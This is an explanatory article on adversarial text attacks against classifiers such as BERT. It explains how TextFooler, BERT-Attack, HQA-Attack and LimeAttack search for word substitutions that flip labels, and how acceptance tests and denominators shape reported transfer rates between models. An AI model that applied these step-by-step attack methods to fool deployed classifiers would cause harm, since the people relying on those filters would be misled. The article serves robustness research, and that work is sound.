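# Adversarial text examples: how an attack's test for success affects transfer between models

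## How a text attack defines success, and how transfer is measured

An adversarial text example is a text that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, gives it the wrong label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a pre-trained language model, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence, although readers would still take the sentence as praise.

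Adversarial text examples often transfer, meaning that a text that fools one model also fools another that played no part in building it. The first is the source model, whose outputs the attack uses while changing the text, and the second is the target model. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can build examples on their own model and then send them to a system they cannot inspect. It is also useful for diagnosis. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* that examples which fool many models reflect biases in the training data. Many papers call the source model the "target model" or "victim", and some use one word for both models.

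Some attacks produce examples that transfer between models far more often than others do. One possible reason is that attacks use different rules for when to stop. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may overfit to the source model, producing a text that barely fools it, perhaps by exploiting a peculiarity that other models lack. An attack that continues until the source model is confidently wrong might produce examples that transfer more often. Testing this idea requires separating several things that published percentages tend to combine.

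### Scores, substitutions and access

A classifier with $K$ labels computes one number per label for each text $x$, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is what people usually mean by the model's confidence.

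Most attacks on text work by word substitution: they replace words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the TextFooler attack, write the requirement for a valid example $x'$ as two conditions:

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

Here $F$ gives the predicted label, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close two texts are in meaning and grammar, and $\epsilon$ is the minimum similarity the attacker will accept. Without a similarity constraint the task would be trivial, since anyone can make a positive review negative by rewriting it. The constraint means the attack has to search through possible alterations for one that succeeds. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes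 for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For twenty words with five substitutes each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion, so no attack tries them all.

The similarity condition rests on the assumption that the altered text still has the same correct label. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on a task where a computer can work out the right answer. Models had to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and a symbolic solver recomputed the answer after every alteration. TextFooler appeared to succeed on 84% of the texts, but the figure fell to 10.1% once the solver had corrected the labels. In most of the apparent successes, the model was right to change its answer. Logic is an extreme case, because changing one word can reverse whether a statement follows, while a similar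 change is less likely to alter the correct label of a film review.

How an attack searches depends on what information it can get from the model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks on image classifiers this way, and the same division works for text. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate how a small change in the input would change the scores. Score-based attacks, such as TextFooler, can only submit texts and read the resulting probabilities. Decision-based attacks, which text researchers usually call hard-label attacks, get only the predicted label. A hard-label attack can therefore detect that the label has changed, but it cannot require the model to be confident in the wrong label unless it uses another model.

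In a transfer experiment, these levels of access apply to the source model. The attack creates its examples without access to the target model, and the finished examples are then tested on it.

### Where the acceptance test sits

Morris and colleagues built a software library, also called TextAttack, around the observation that every text attack consists of four parts:

- a goal function, which determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded;
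- constraints, which rule out altered texts that stray too far from the original;
- a transformation, which generates candidate changes such as synonym swaps;
- a search method, which chooses among the candidates and queries the model.

The scheme caught on; the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts it and extends it.

According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the goal function sets the conditions for success and supplies the score that the search tries to raise. The conditions form the acceptance test, which determines whether an altered text counts as a success and the search may end. The score feeds the step rule, which determines whether the attack keeps or discards a substitution during the search. In the library's standard goal function for classifiers, an altered text $x'$ passes the acceptance test if its top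 label differs from the correct label $y$, and its score is $1 - p_y(x')$.

Beam search, one of the library's search methods, uses both rules. It keeps a small set of altered texts, eight by default. In each round, it follows the step rule by generating every permitted change to each text, scoring the results and keeping the eight best. It then applies the acceptance test to the single best text. The search ends when that text passes, when no permitted change remains, or when the attack has used up its queries.

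The rules can disagree about which text is best only when there are three or more labels. With two, lowering the correct label's probability raises the other's by the same amount. Suppose there are three labels, and for one candidate text the model assigns 0.40 to the correct label and 0.45 and 0.15 to the wrong ones, so its prediction has flipped. For a second candidate, it assigns 0.35 to the correct label and 0.33 and 0.32 to the wrong ones, so its prediction has not flipped. The second candidate still has the higher score (0.65 against 0.60), so the TextAttack code examines only that one and keeps searching, even though the first was already a successful example.

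Other attacks use the same test to choose each step and to define success. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, designed for images, starts from a picture so distorted that the model already mislabels it. It then takes small random steps back towards the original, keeping a step only if the model still mislabels the picture. Since the attack stops when it can get no closer to the original, its finished examples lie right next to the boundary between the labels. Brendel and colleagues note that other criteria can be used instead, such as a threshold on confidence scores.

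Of the sixteen published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their library, thirteen have the same goal, untargeted classification, which means pushing the prediction to any wrong label. By default, any change of label counts as success. The constraints differ between attacks and can greatly affect the success rate. When Yoo and colleagues ran the same plain greedy search against BERT on Yelp reviews, it succeeded on 39.5% of texts with one set of synonyms and constraints, 63.2% with another and 93.2% with a third. A difference in results between two published attacks is therefore weak evidence about their tests for success, unless the comparison holds the other components constant.

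### Label flip, margin and threshold

The margin puts a number on how wrong the model is. Write $s_k$ for the score of label $k$. The margin of an altered text is the score of the best wrong label minus that of the correct one:

$$m(x') = \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x') - s_y(x')$$

The margin is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score. It is negative while the model is still right and positive once the top-scoring label has changed, which is called a label flip. The scores can be logits or probabilities, and it is important to check which, because a logit margin can be 2 but a probability margin can't exceed 1. The logit margin equals the logarithm of the wrong label's probability divided by the correct label's probability.

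The two commonest kinds of acceptance test follow directly:

$$\text{label flip: } m(x') > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{confidence threshold: } m(x') > \kappa \ \text{ or } \ \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x') > \tau$$

With two labels, the versions of the threshold are interchangeable. Requiring 90% probability for the wrong label ($\tau = 0.9$) is the same as requiring a probability margin of 0.8 or a logit margin of about 2.2. They are no longer equivalent when there are more labels, because the probability not assigned to the top wrong label may go to the correct label or to the other wrong ones.

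The library offers a third version, a ceiling on the correct label's probability. In the code of the TextAttack goal function, setting the ceiling replaces the flip test instead of adding to it, so an attack can count as successful without changing the model's label. For example, suppose a news classifier has four topics and the attack uses a ceiling of 0.4. A text with probabilities of 0.39 for the correct topic and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.16 for the others counts as a success, though the model still labels it correctly. Only a ceiling of $1/K$ or lower, where $K$ is the number of labels, guarantees a flip.

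An attack can also require an altered text to fool several source models. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) accepts a text if it fools at least half of them. In one example, changing "poor stability" to "short stability" in a financial text fooled two of three source models. XLM-RoBERTa, which was not one of the three, classified the original as negative with 90% confidence and the altered text as positive with 50.2%. This counts as a transfer, just as it would if the target had been certain, but a retrained copy of the same target might well have classified the altered text as negative.

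### What the percentages are percentages of

Even on the source model alone, one run yields several valid figures. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes an attack on 200 film reviews. The model got 43 wrong before any attack, so the library skipped them. The attack flipped 128 of the other 157, for an attack success rate of 81.5%. After-attack accuracy, the share of all texts that the model classified correctly and the attack failed to flip, is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. Jin and colleagues report after-attack accuracy for TextFooler, which cut BERT's accuracy on a set of film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy gives a success rate of 86.6%.

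Measuring transfer involves a second model, so there are more possible denominators for the success rate. In the strict sense, the transfer rate is the share of examples accepted on the source model that also fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the fooling rate and defines it as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the source and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also defines transfer as a conditional probability, because the joint probability of fooling both models would not isolate transfer. It would also depend on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the source.

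Many papers measure transfer differently. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports the target model's accuracy on the accepted examples, so a lower number means better transfer. For Yelp reviews transferred from BERT to an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, accuracy is 52.5%, which means that 47.5% of the examples fooled the target. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) uses a measure where higher is better, and reports more than 80% for examples exchanged between two models. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), which studies sensor readings, divides the number of examples that fool the target by the total number of samples.

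The number of attempts per text also affects the success rate. Gaskell and colleagues' attack, which makes random choices, fooled its source model on 28.6% of texts with one attempt each. When it made sixteen attempts per text and kept whichever fooled the source best, the figure rose to 47%. This selection is legitimate as long as it is based on the source model's results. Counting a text as transferred if any of sixteen versions fools the *target* inflates the transfer rate. If each version had a 10% chance of fooling the target, independently of the rest, at least one would succeed 81% of the time. Versions of one text are hardly independent, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a rate over sixteen attempts still isn't comparable to a rate over one.

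### Texts the target already gets wrong

An attack normally skips texts that the source model already misclassifies, but not those that the target model already misclassifies. If the target mislabels a fifth of ordinary texts, an attack that has no effect on it could still show a transfer rate of 20%.

Some published transfer figures may include mistakes the target model would have made without an attack. *A Context-Aware Approach* tested ESIM, a network designed for sentence pairs, on MNLI, a dataset in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. ESIM got 65.1% of the examples built against BERT right and 34.9% wrong. But the ESIM that Jin and colleagues trained got only about 77% of ordinary MNLI pairs right. If the two ESIMs were of similar quality, a good part of that 34.9% may be mistakes ESIM would have made anyway. That part is probably less than the full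 23 points, since the examples come from pairs that BERT got right, and those tend to be easier. On Yelp, where Jin and colleagues' LSTM was about 96% accurate, the correction would be small. *A Context-Aware Approach*'s conclusion that transfer is higher on Yelp than on MNLI therefore still holds, and the true gap is probably wider than the reported one.

The clean remedy is to drop those texts. Let $A_s$ be the texts for which the attack found an acceptable example on source $s$, and $C_t$ the texts that target $t$ classifies correctly before any change. Then

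$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{number of texts in } A_s \cap C_t \text{ whose altered version fools } t}{\text{number of texts in } A_s \cap C_t}$$

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a paper on images, makes the same exclusion to separate failures caused by the attack from existing errors. However, its denominator is all of $C_t$, whether or not the example worked on the source. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) keeps an input only if every system in the comparison handles it correctly before the attack. All the models are then tested on the same inputs, but the set is smaller and presumably easier.

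The drop in accuracy is a rougher measure. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) takes the target's accuracy on 245 original texts from each of two datasets and subtracts its accuracy on the altered versions. But alterations sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets some of the attack's successes. Suppose a target misclassifies 20 of 100 texts, and the attack changes 30 of the 80 right answers to wrong and 5 of the 20 wrong answers to right. The same experiment then gives a raw error rate of 45%, a drop in accuracy of 25 points, and a success rate of 37.5% (30 of 80) if the texts misclassified before the attack are excluded.

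Yuan and colleagues instead subtract a base rate for each target model, because some models are easier to fool than others. To measure it, they train a second copy of the target from a different random starting point and record how often adversarial examples made for one copy also fool the other. A 50% transfer rate into a model with a 60% base rate then counts as stronger transfer than a 70% rate into a model with a 90% base rate.

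### Twenty-seven against thirty

Suppose an attack runs on 100 texts that the source and target models both classify correctly. Under a lax test that only requires the source model's label to change, the attack succeeds on 90 texts, and 30% of those examples transfer, so 27 fool the target. Under a stricter test, such as a high confidence threshold, it succeeds on only 50, but 60% of those transfer, so 30 fool the target.

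| Figure a paper might print | Lax test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on the source model | 90% | 50% |
| Transfer rate over accepted examples | 30% | 60% |
| Target accuracy on accepted examples | 70% | 40% |
| Share of all 100 texts that fool the target | 27% | 30% |

The transfer rate has doubled, but only three more of the 100 texts fool the target. The transfer rate matters to an attacker for whom each failed attempt is a risk, perhaps because the target's owner will notice and block them, while an attacker who wants to get as many texts as possible past the target should look at the number that succeed.

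The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two attacks in real results. In Gaskell and colleagues' experiment, 64.6% of TextFooler's successful examples against one model also fooled a smaller model of the same family, compared with 55.1% for a version of HotFlip, another word-substitution attack. But TextFooler had succeeded on only 10.1% of texts against the first model, and HotFlip on 21.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all texts on which each attack fooled both models, about 11.8% for HotFlip and 6.5% for TextFooler. These attacks differ in much more than their acceptance tests, so the comparison shows only how much the denominator can matter.

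A strict test may raise the transfer rate in two ways. It may filter out texts that were never going to transfer, or it may make the search continue past the first flip and so produce stronger examples. In the invented case, if the two runs differ only in the acceptance test, the 50 texts that pass the strict test are all among the 90 that passed the lax one, since a text with a confident wrong label has necessarily flipped. Filtering alone could then leave at most the original 27 successes among 50 texts, which would raise the rate from 30% to 54%. The strict test's actual rate is 60%, or 30 successes, so the extra edits must account for at least three of these and could account for many more. Finding out how many would require the transfer rate of the lax test's examples on those same 50 texts.

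## TextFooler and BERT-Attack: stopping at the first label flip

TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two widely used attacks, apply the lax test in its simplest form. They stop searching as soon as the source model's label changes, however narrowly. Both papers also tested how well their examples transfer between named models, so their results may show whether stopping early produces weak examples.

### How TextFooler searches

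TextFooler, the score-based attack by Jin and colleagues, starts by ranking the words. It deletes each word $w$ in turn and records how far the correct label's probability falls:

$$I_w = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus w})$$

Here $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If deleting $w$ alone flips the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. With two labels, this doubles the score. TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

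Much of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks words to choose which to change. On MR, a set of short film reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3%.

Starting from the top of the list, TextFooler deals with one word at a time:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours, using word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
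2. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that change the meaning too much, as measured by a sentence encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a vector).
4. It queries the source model on whatever is left.

If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one among them that is most similar to the original text, and the attack ends. This choice doesn't depend on the source model's confidence in the wrong label. If no candidate flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one that most reduces the source model's probability for the correct label, if any does, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if no words are left to try.

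According to TextAttack's notes on its own version of the attack, the released code uses a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, so it considers more candidates than the paper suggests. It also omits a division by π when comparing sentences, which makes the sentence check stricter because a nominal threshold of 0.5 becomes about 0.84.

### What BERT-Attack changes

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this outline but takes its replacement words from a second copy of BERT, used as a language model to predict which words fit a given position. It also ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it, and measuring how far the correct label's logit falls.

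The attack takes the $K$ most probable words at each position, where $K$ is 48 in the settings that TextAttack obtained from an author. The original word stays in the input while BERT makes these predictions, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog". Words that fit the context can still mean the opposite of the original, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attack also ranks combinations of pieces by how likely they are under the language model.

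BERT-Attack also stops more abruptly than TextFooler. It tries the candidates one at a time and returns the first that flips the label. If none does, it keeps the candidate with the lowest logit for the correct label and goes on to the next word.

Li and colleagues did not check sentence similarity during the search, but filtered out dissimilar examples after the attack had finished. TextAttack's version checks similarity during the search, so it can reject a dissimilar candidate and try another. The two versions can therefore return different examples for the same text, even though their acceptance tests are identical.

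On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words when attacking BERT, and TextFooler changed 6.1%. BERT-Attack also used fewer than half as many queries (454 vs. 1,134) and left BERT with slightly lower accuracy (11.4% vs. 13.6%).

### Both searches on one sentence

Suppose a source model labels "The film is funny and touching" positive with 96% probability, and both attacks rank "touching" first and "funny" second. All the scores here are invented.

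| Attack and word | Candidate | Probability of "negative" | Similarity to original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, "touching" | moving | 0.07 | 0.97 | discarded |
| | affecting | 0.35 | 0.94 | kept, search continues |
| TextFooler, "funny" | humorous | 0.42 | 0.93 | discarded |
| | amusing | 0.51 | 0.91 | accepted, search ends |
| | comical | 0.88 | 0.87 | discarded |
| BERT-Attack, "touching" | sweet | 0.06 | not checked | no flip |
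| | emotional | 0.53 | not checked | accepted, search ends |
| | sentimental | 0.90 | not checked | never tried |

TextFooler returns "The film is amusing and affecting". The word "comical" would have flipped the label much more convincingly, but "amusing" was closer to the original. BERT-Attack returns "The film is funny and emotional" without trying "sentimental".

Either attack can end with a wider margin than this. If "comical" had been the only word to change the label, TextFooler would have accepted it at 0.88. But the last substitution raises the margin from below zero, so the final margin can't exceed the change that word causes. One word will usually move the score only a little in a 200-word review, but in an eight-word sentence it could take the model from confidently right to confidently wrong. Short texts may therefore end up with larger margins under the same test.

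### The boundary explanation

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) proposed that TextFooler's examples transfer poorly because they only narrowly flip the source model's label. They built examples against three sentiment classifiers (two LSTMs and a convolutional network) and tested them on BERT. Of the three attacks they compared, TextFooler fooled BERT least often. They noticed that in its examples, the source model's scores for the two labels were very close. They concluded that TextFooler moves a text just across the source model's decision boundary, with changes so specific to that model that they are unlikely to fool others.

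This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Xu and colleagues don't count the narrow flips or compare transfer between narrow and wide ones. They describe the other two attacks, HotFlip and TYC, as also checking for a label change while replacing words, so the acceptance test is unlikely to explain why the attacks transfer differently. TYC, whose examples transferred best, altered the texts far more. In one matched comparison on short Yelp reviews, its examples scored 41.2 for word overlap with the originals, against 88.5 for TextFooler's. Heavier rewriting could fool BERT by changing or garbling the meaning. TextFooler's choice of the most similar candidate that flips the label may still matter, since small changes in meaning probably go with small changes in the classifier's score.

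General work on adversarial examples helps to explain why they transfer at all. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together, even in arbitrary directions. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they also found that the distance from an input to one model's boundary is typically greater than the distance between that boundary and another model's in the same direction. An attack that has crossed the source model's boundary has therefore usually covered most of the distance to the target model's. The remaining distance, though relatively small, may still be greater than the distance by which a narrow flip overshoots the source model's boundary.

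*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends solely on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the example. This is close to true by definition, because a model mislabels a text exactly when the text is on the wrong side of that model's boundary. The argument does not show how well the source model's margin predicts whether the target model will mislabel the text.

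A toy model shows why that matters. The numbers are invented, and no published study estimated them:

$$m_{\text{target}} = 0.8\,m - 0.5 + e, \qquad e \sim N(0, 1)$$

Here $m$ is the source model's logit margin, which equals its log-odds in favour of the wrong label. The example fools the target when $m_{\text{target}}$ is positive. This happens with probability $\Phi(0.8m - 0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

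The 0.8 is the average increase in target margin for each extra unit of source margin. The −0.5 represents overfitting to the source model. The search tries dozens of words and keeps those that happen to move the source model most, so some of their effect will be specific to that model. The random term $e$, which follows a standard normal distribution, covers all other differences between the models.

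An example accepted with a wrong-label probability of 0.51 has a source margin of about 0.04 and fools the target about 32% of the time. If the search had instead chosen "comical", with a wrong-label probability of 0.88, the margin would be about 2 and the chance of fooling the target about 86%.

The toy model assumes two labels, a straight-line relationship that is the same for every text, and random differences that don't depend on the source margin. Its most doubtful assumption is that the relationship stays the same however the attack reached its margin. A search that continues past the flip keeps picking words for their effect on the source model, so the penalty for selection might grow with the margin. Requiring more confidence would then help less than the toy model predicts, and might not help at all.

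Low transfer after narrow flips doesn't show whether the source margin affects transfer. If the 0.8 were zero, meaning the margin had no effect on the target, an example accepted at 0.51 would still transfer about 31% of the time. Determining whether the margin matters requires comparing examples with different margins.

### The published transfer results

Jin and colleagues measured transfer on IMDB and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each dataset, they trained three models on the same training set, collected the examples that fooled one model and tested them on the other two. InferSent, like ESIM, is a network for sentence pairs. The table shows their results and each target model's accuracy on ordinary test texts.

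| Source → target | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Accuracy on transferred examples | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IMDB** | | | |
| WordCNN → WordLSTM | 89.8% | 84.9% | 4.9 |
| WordCNN → BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% | 0.7 |
| WordLSTM → WordCNN | 89.2% | 74.9% | 14.3 |
| WordLSTM → BERT | 90.9% | 87.9% | 3.0 |
| BERT → WordCNN | 89.2% | 84.1% | 5.1 |
| BERT → WordLSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% | 4.7 |
| **SNLI** | | | |
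| InferSent → ESIM | 86.5% | 62.7% | 23.8 |
| InferSent → BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% | 21.7 |
| ESIM → InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% | 34.9 |
| ESIM → BERT | 89.4% | 59.3% | 30.1 |
| BERT → InferSent | 84.3% | 58.2% | 26.1 |
| BERT → ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% | 31.9 |

The drops are only a rough guide, because texts that the source model classified correctly before the attack are probably easier than average for the target too. Even so, transfer on IMDB was very weak. Examples built against WordCNN lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point, while the smallest drop on SNLI was 21.7 points.

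The acceptance test was the same throughout, so it can't explain this difference by itself, but it might in combination with text length. The sentences that TextFooler altered in SNLI average eight words, while IMDB reviews average 215, and a single substitution should move a short text further past the decision boundary. *LimeAttack* (2023) offers a little support for the idea that length matters, though it used a different attack. Its examples, built on BERT from MR's short film reviews, cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 80.7% to 58.5%. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, however, transfer was better on long Yelp reviews than on the short sentences of MNLI.

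Another possibility is that the attack changed the correct answer more often on sentence pairs. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid in a red hat who is running, from which "a kid is running" follows but "a girl is running" doesn't. A target model that correctly gave these two sentences different labels would be recorded in the table as fooled. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, the two labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews in MR and 85% of the SNLI pairs.

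Li and colleagues found a wider gap with BERT-Attack. Altering the text lowered people's accuracy from 91% to 85% on IMDB reviews, but from 90% to 70% on MNLI. Some of that 20-point fall may reflect confusing wording rather than a change in the correct answer. Either way, much of the apparent transfer on sentence pairs may have little to do with weaknesses the models share.

### Which models transfer to which

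Jin and colleagues' table gives little support for their conclusion that examples built on the more accurate source model, BERT, transfer better. A fair comparison holds the target fixed, and the table allows four such comparisons between BERT and another source. BERT does better in only one, when the target is ESIM. WordLSTM beats it by 9.2 points when the target is WordCNN, and ESIM beats it by 8.8 points when the target is InferSent. In the fourth, WordCNN leads by 0.2 points, effectively a tie.

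Similarity between models may affect transfer more than accuracy does. On MNLI, Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on ESIM and two sizes of BERT. Each BERT correctly classified 43% to 45% of the examples built on the other BERT, but 59% to 60% of those built on ESIM. The two BERTs share an architecture and a method of pre-training, so they may well rely on the same cues in a text. BERT-Attack drew its replacement words from the smaller BERT for all three models, so the source of the words can't alone explain the difference.

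In Jin and colleagues' IMDB results, the largest drop in accuracy likewise occurred between two related models, WordLSTM and WordCNN, which used the same pre-trained word vectors. Examples built on WordLSTM lowered WordCNN's accuracy by 14.3 points, but examples built on WordCNN lowered WordLSTM's by only 4.9. Similarity is the same in both directions, so something else must also have mattered, perhaps the margins at which the two searches stopped or how robust each model was. Yuan and colleagues later studied the influence of the models more systematically.

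Models trained on the same texts can learn the same unreliable associations between words and labels, which could explain why adversarial examples transfer at all. But this can't explain the differences in transfer within either dataset, because every model had the same training set.

The toy model shows how much could depend on these other factors. If every source margin stays at 0.04, changing the constant from −1.3 to zero raises the transfer rate from about 10% to about 50%, roughly the range of error rates in the table. The constant reflects how much of the attack's effect the two models share, so transfer rates could vary this much without any change in the acceptance test or in the margins it produces.

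Neither paper reports the source margins of its examples. Anyone who reran the attacks could record the margins and check whether examples with larger ones transfer more often. That still might not show that a larger margin causes transfer, since a text on which one model flips with high confidence may be easy to attack on any model. A better test would save each text at its first flip, continue the search until the source model was confident in the wrong label, and try both versions on the same target model.

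## HQA-Attack, LimeAttack and local search: keeping the changes small

A hard-label attack lacks the scores that guide TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Until the label flips, every query returns the same label, so a substitution that almost flipped it looks the same as one that had no effect.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways around this problem. "Outside-in" attacks start with a text changed so heavily that its label has already flipped, then undo changes for as long as the label stays flipped. "Inside-out" attacks start with the original text and use queries to find the words that keep the label from changing. PivotAttack is an inside-out attack. It keeps a few words fixed, changes the rest at random and counts how often the label stays the same. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping only "great" did not hold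 the label steady, but keeping both "great" and "character" did, so the attack replaces those two words.

Both kinds of attack are designed to change the text as little as possible. Smaller changes are harder to notice, but they might also leave a text that only just fools the source model.

### HQA-Attack: change everything, then put words back

The outside-in attack of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, has three stages:

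1. **Random start.** The attack replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label flips.
2. **Restoration.** It puts original words back one at a time, as the reversible jump attack also does. Each round, it restores the word that brings the text closest to the original in meaning, provided the label stays wrong. The stage ends when restoring any one of the remaining words would bring back the correct label.
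3. **Optimisation.** It looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed. For each word, it tries five random synonyms and keeps the most similar one that preserves the flip. It then estimates which direction in the space of word vectors would increase the similarity further, which takes no queries, and picks a synonym in that direction. Finally, it starts again from the original text and inserts the new synonyms until the label flips.

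The attack repeats the second and third stages and returns the text most similar to the original that it has found. Throughout, it accepts only texts that flip the model's label, and it chooses between those by similarity.

The later stages remove most of the initial changes. When the source model was a convolutional network trained on MR's film reviews, the random start changed 39.2% of the words and the full attack changed 11.2%. On Yelp, the share of words changed fell from 38.6% to 6.3%. Restoration contributed most on Yelp, where the attack changed 19.3% of the words without it and 7.9% without optimisation.

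### How the margin shrinks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that restoration and optimisation both bring the example closer to the decision boundary. They give this as an interpretation and did not measure it. An invented case shows why it is plausible. Suppose a source model classifies "Gripping story, beautifully acted throughout" as positive with a logit margin of −2.4, and each substitution adds a fixed amount to the margin:

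- "grabbing" for "gripping": +1.5
- "tale" for "story": −0.1
- "prettily" for "beautifully": +1.4
- "performed" for "acted": +0.4
- "everywhere" for "throughout": +0.6

| Text | Words changed | Margin | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing tale, prettily performed everywhere | 5 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Grabbing tale, prettily performed throughout | 4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Grabbing tale, prettily acted throughout | 3 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
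| Grabbing story, prettily acted throughout | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Grabbing story, gorgeously acted throughout | 2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The attack first tries restoring "gripping", which would recover the most meaning. But that would lower the margin to −0.1, so it restores "throughout" instead. Two rounds later, restoring "story" slightly raises the margin, because "tale" had been helping the model get the answer right. Restoring either remaining word would then undo the flip, so restoration ends. In the optimisation step, the attack replaces "prettily" with "gorgeously", which is closer to "beautifully" but adds only 1.0 to the margin.

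Restoration puts a limit on the margin. Let $C$ be the set of words still changed when it ends, and $x'_{(i)}$ the text with word $i$ restored. Since no single restoration preserves the flip, $m(x'_{(i)}) \leq 0$ for every word in $C$, and therefore

$$0 < m(x') \leq \min_{i \in C} \left[ m(x') - m(x'_{(i)}) \right]$$

The margin can't exceed the effect of the weakest substitution that remains. TextFooler's margin has a looser limit, the effect of its last substitution.

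In the toy model of transfer used earlier for TextFooler, the five-word change would fool the target about 73% of the time and the final text about 34%. The drop could be larger in practice, because restoration undoes changes that aren't needed to fool the source model, and some of them may be needed to fool the target.

HQA-Attack's only evidence on transfer is two news stories, each tested on three models. One fooled two of the models, and the other, about gene therapy for children, fooled all three. The gene therapy story's official label is "World", but all three models chose "Sci/Tech", which many readers would consider the better label.

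### LimeAttack: find the important words first

*LimeAttack* starts from the original text. It makes as many copies as there are words, masks random words in each and gets the source model's label for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients rank the words by importance. This method, called LIME, was originally a way of explaining a model's predictions.

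The attack starts with the most important word, tries up to 50 synonyms and checks whether any flips the label. If several do, it returns the text most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps about ten candidates and moves on to the next word. Without scores to show which candidates are closest to a flip, it keeps some of the most similar, some of the least similar and some at random. With this mixture and 1,000 queries per text, the attack succeeded against BERT on 39.3% of MR reviews. The rate fell to 35.8% when it kept only the most similar candidates, and to 31.5% when it kept only the least similar.

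In the main experiments, the attack could make 100 queries per text and counted as successful only if it changed fewer than 10% of the words. The other four attacks compared start with a heavily changed text. HLBB improves it with a genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack search through the space of word vectors, and TextHacker learns from the outcomes of its earlier changes. The table gives the results against BERT on MR, except for the last column, which shows a separate test of 20 examples from each attack, also built against BERT, on an early ChatGPT model.

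| Attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Fooled ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 26.6% | 5.6% | 97.1% | 2 of 20 |
| TextHoaxer | 27.0% | 5.5% | 97.2% | 2 of 20 |
| LeapAttack | 26.5% | 5.4% | 97.1% | 4 of 20 |
| TextHacker | 26.5% | 6.5% | 94.2% | 4 of 20 |
| LimeAttack | 29.2% | 5.9% | 94.8% | 4 of 20 |

A difference of two texts in twenty could easily be chance. The main transfer test used a convolutional network and an LSTM as targets. LimeAttack's examples lowered these models' accuracy more than the baselines' examples did, though the paper shows the baselines' results only in a chart. LimeAttack's examples were also less similar to the originals than those of three baselines, which weakly supports the idea that larger changes transfer better. But TextHacker's examples transferred less well than LimeAttack's, even though they had more words changed and were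 slightly less similar to the originals.

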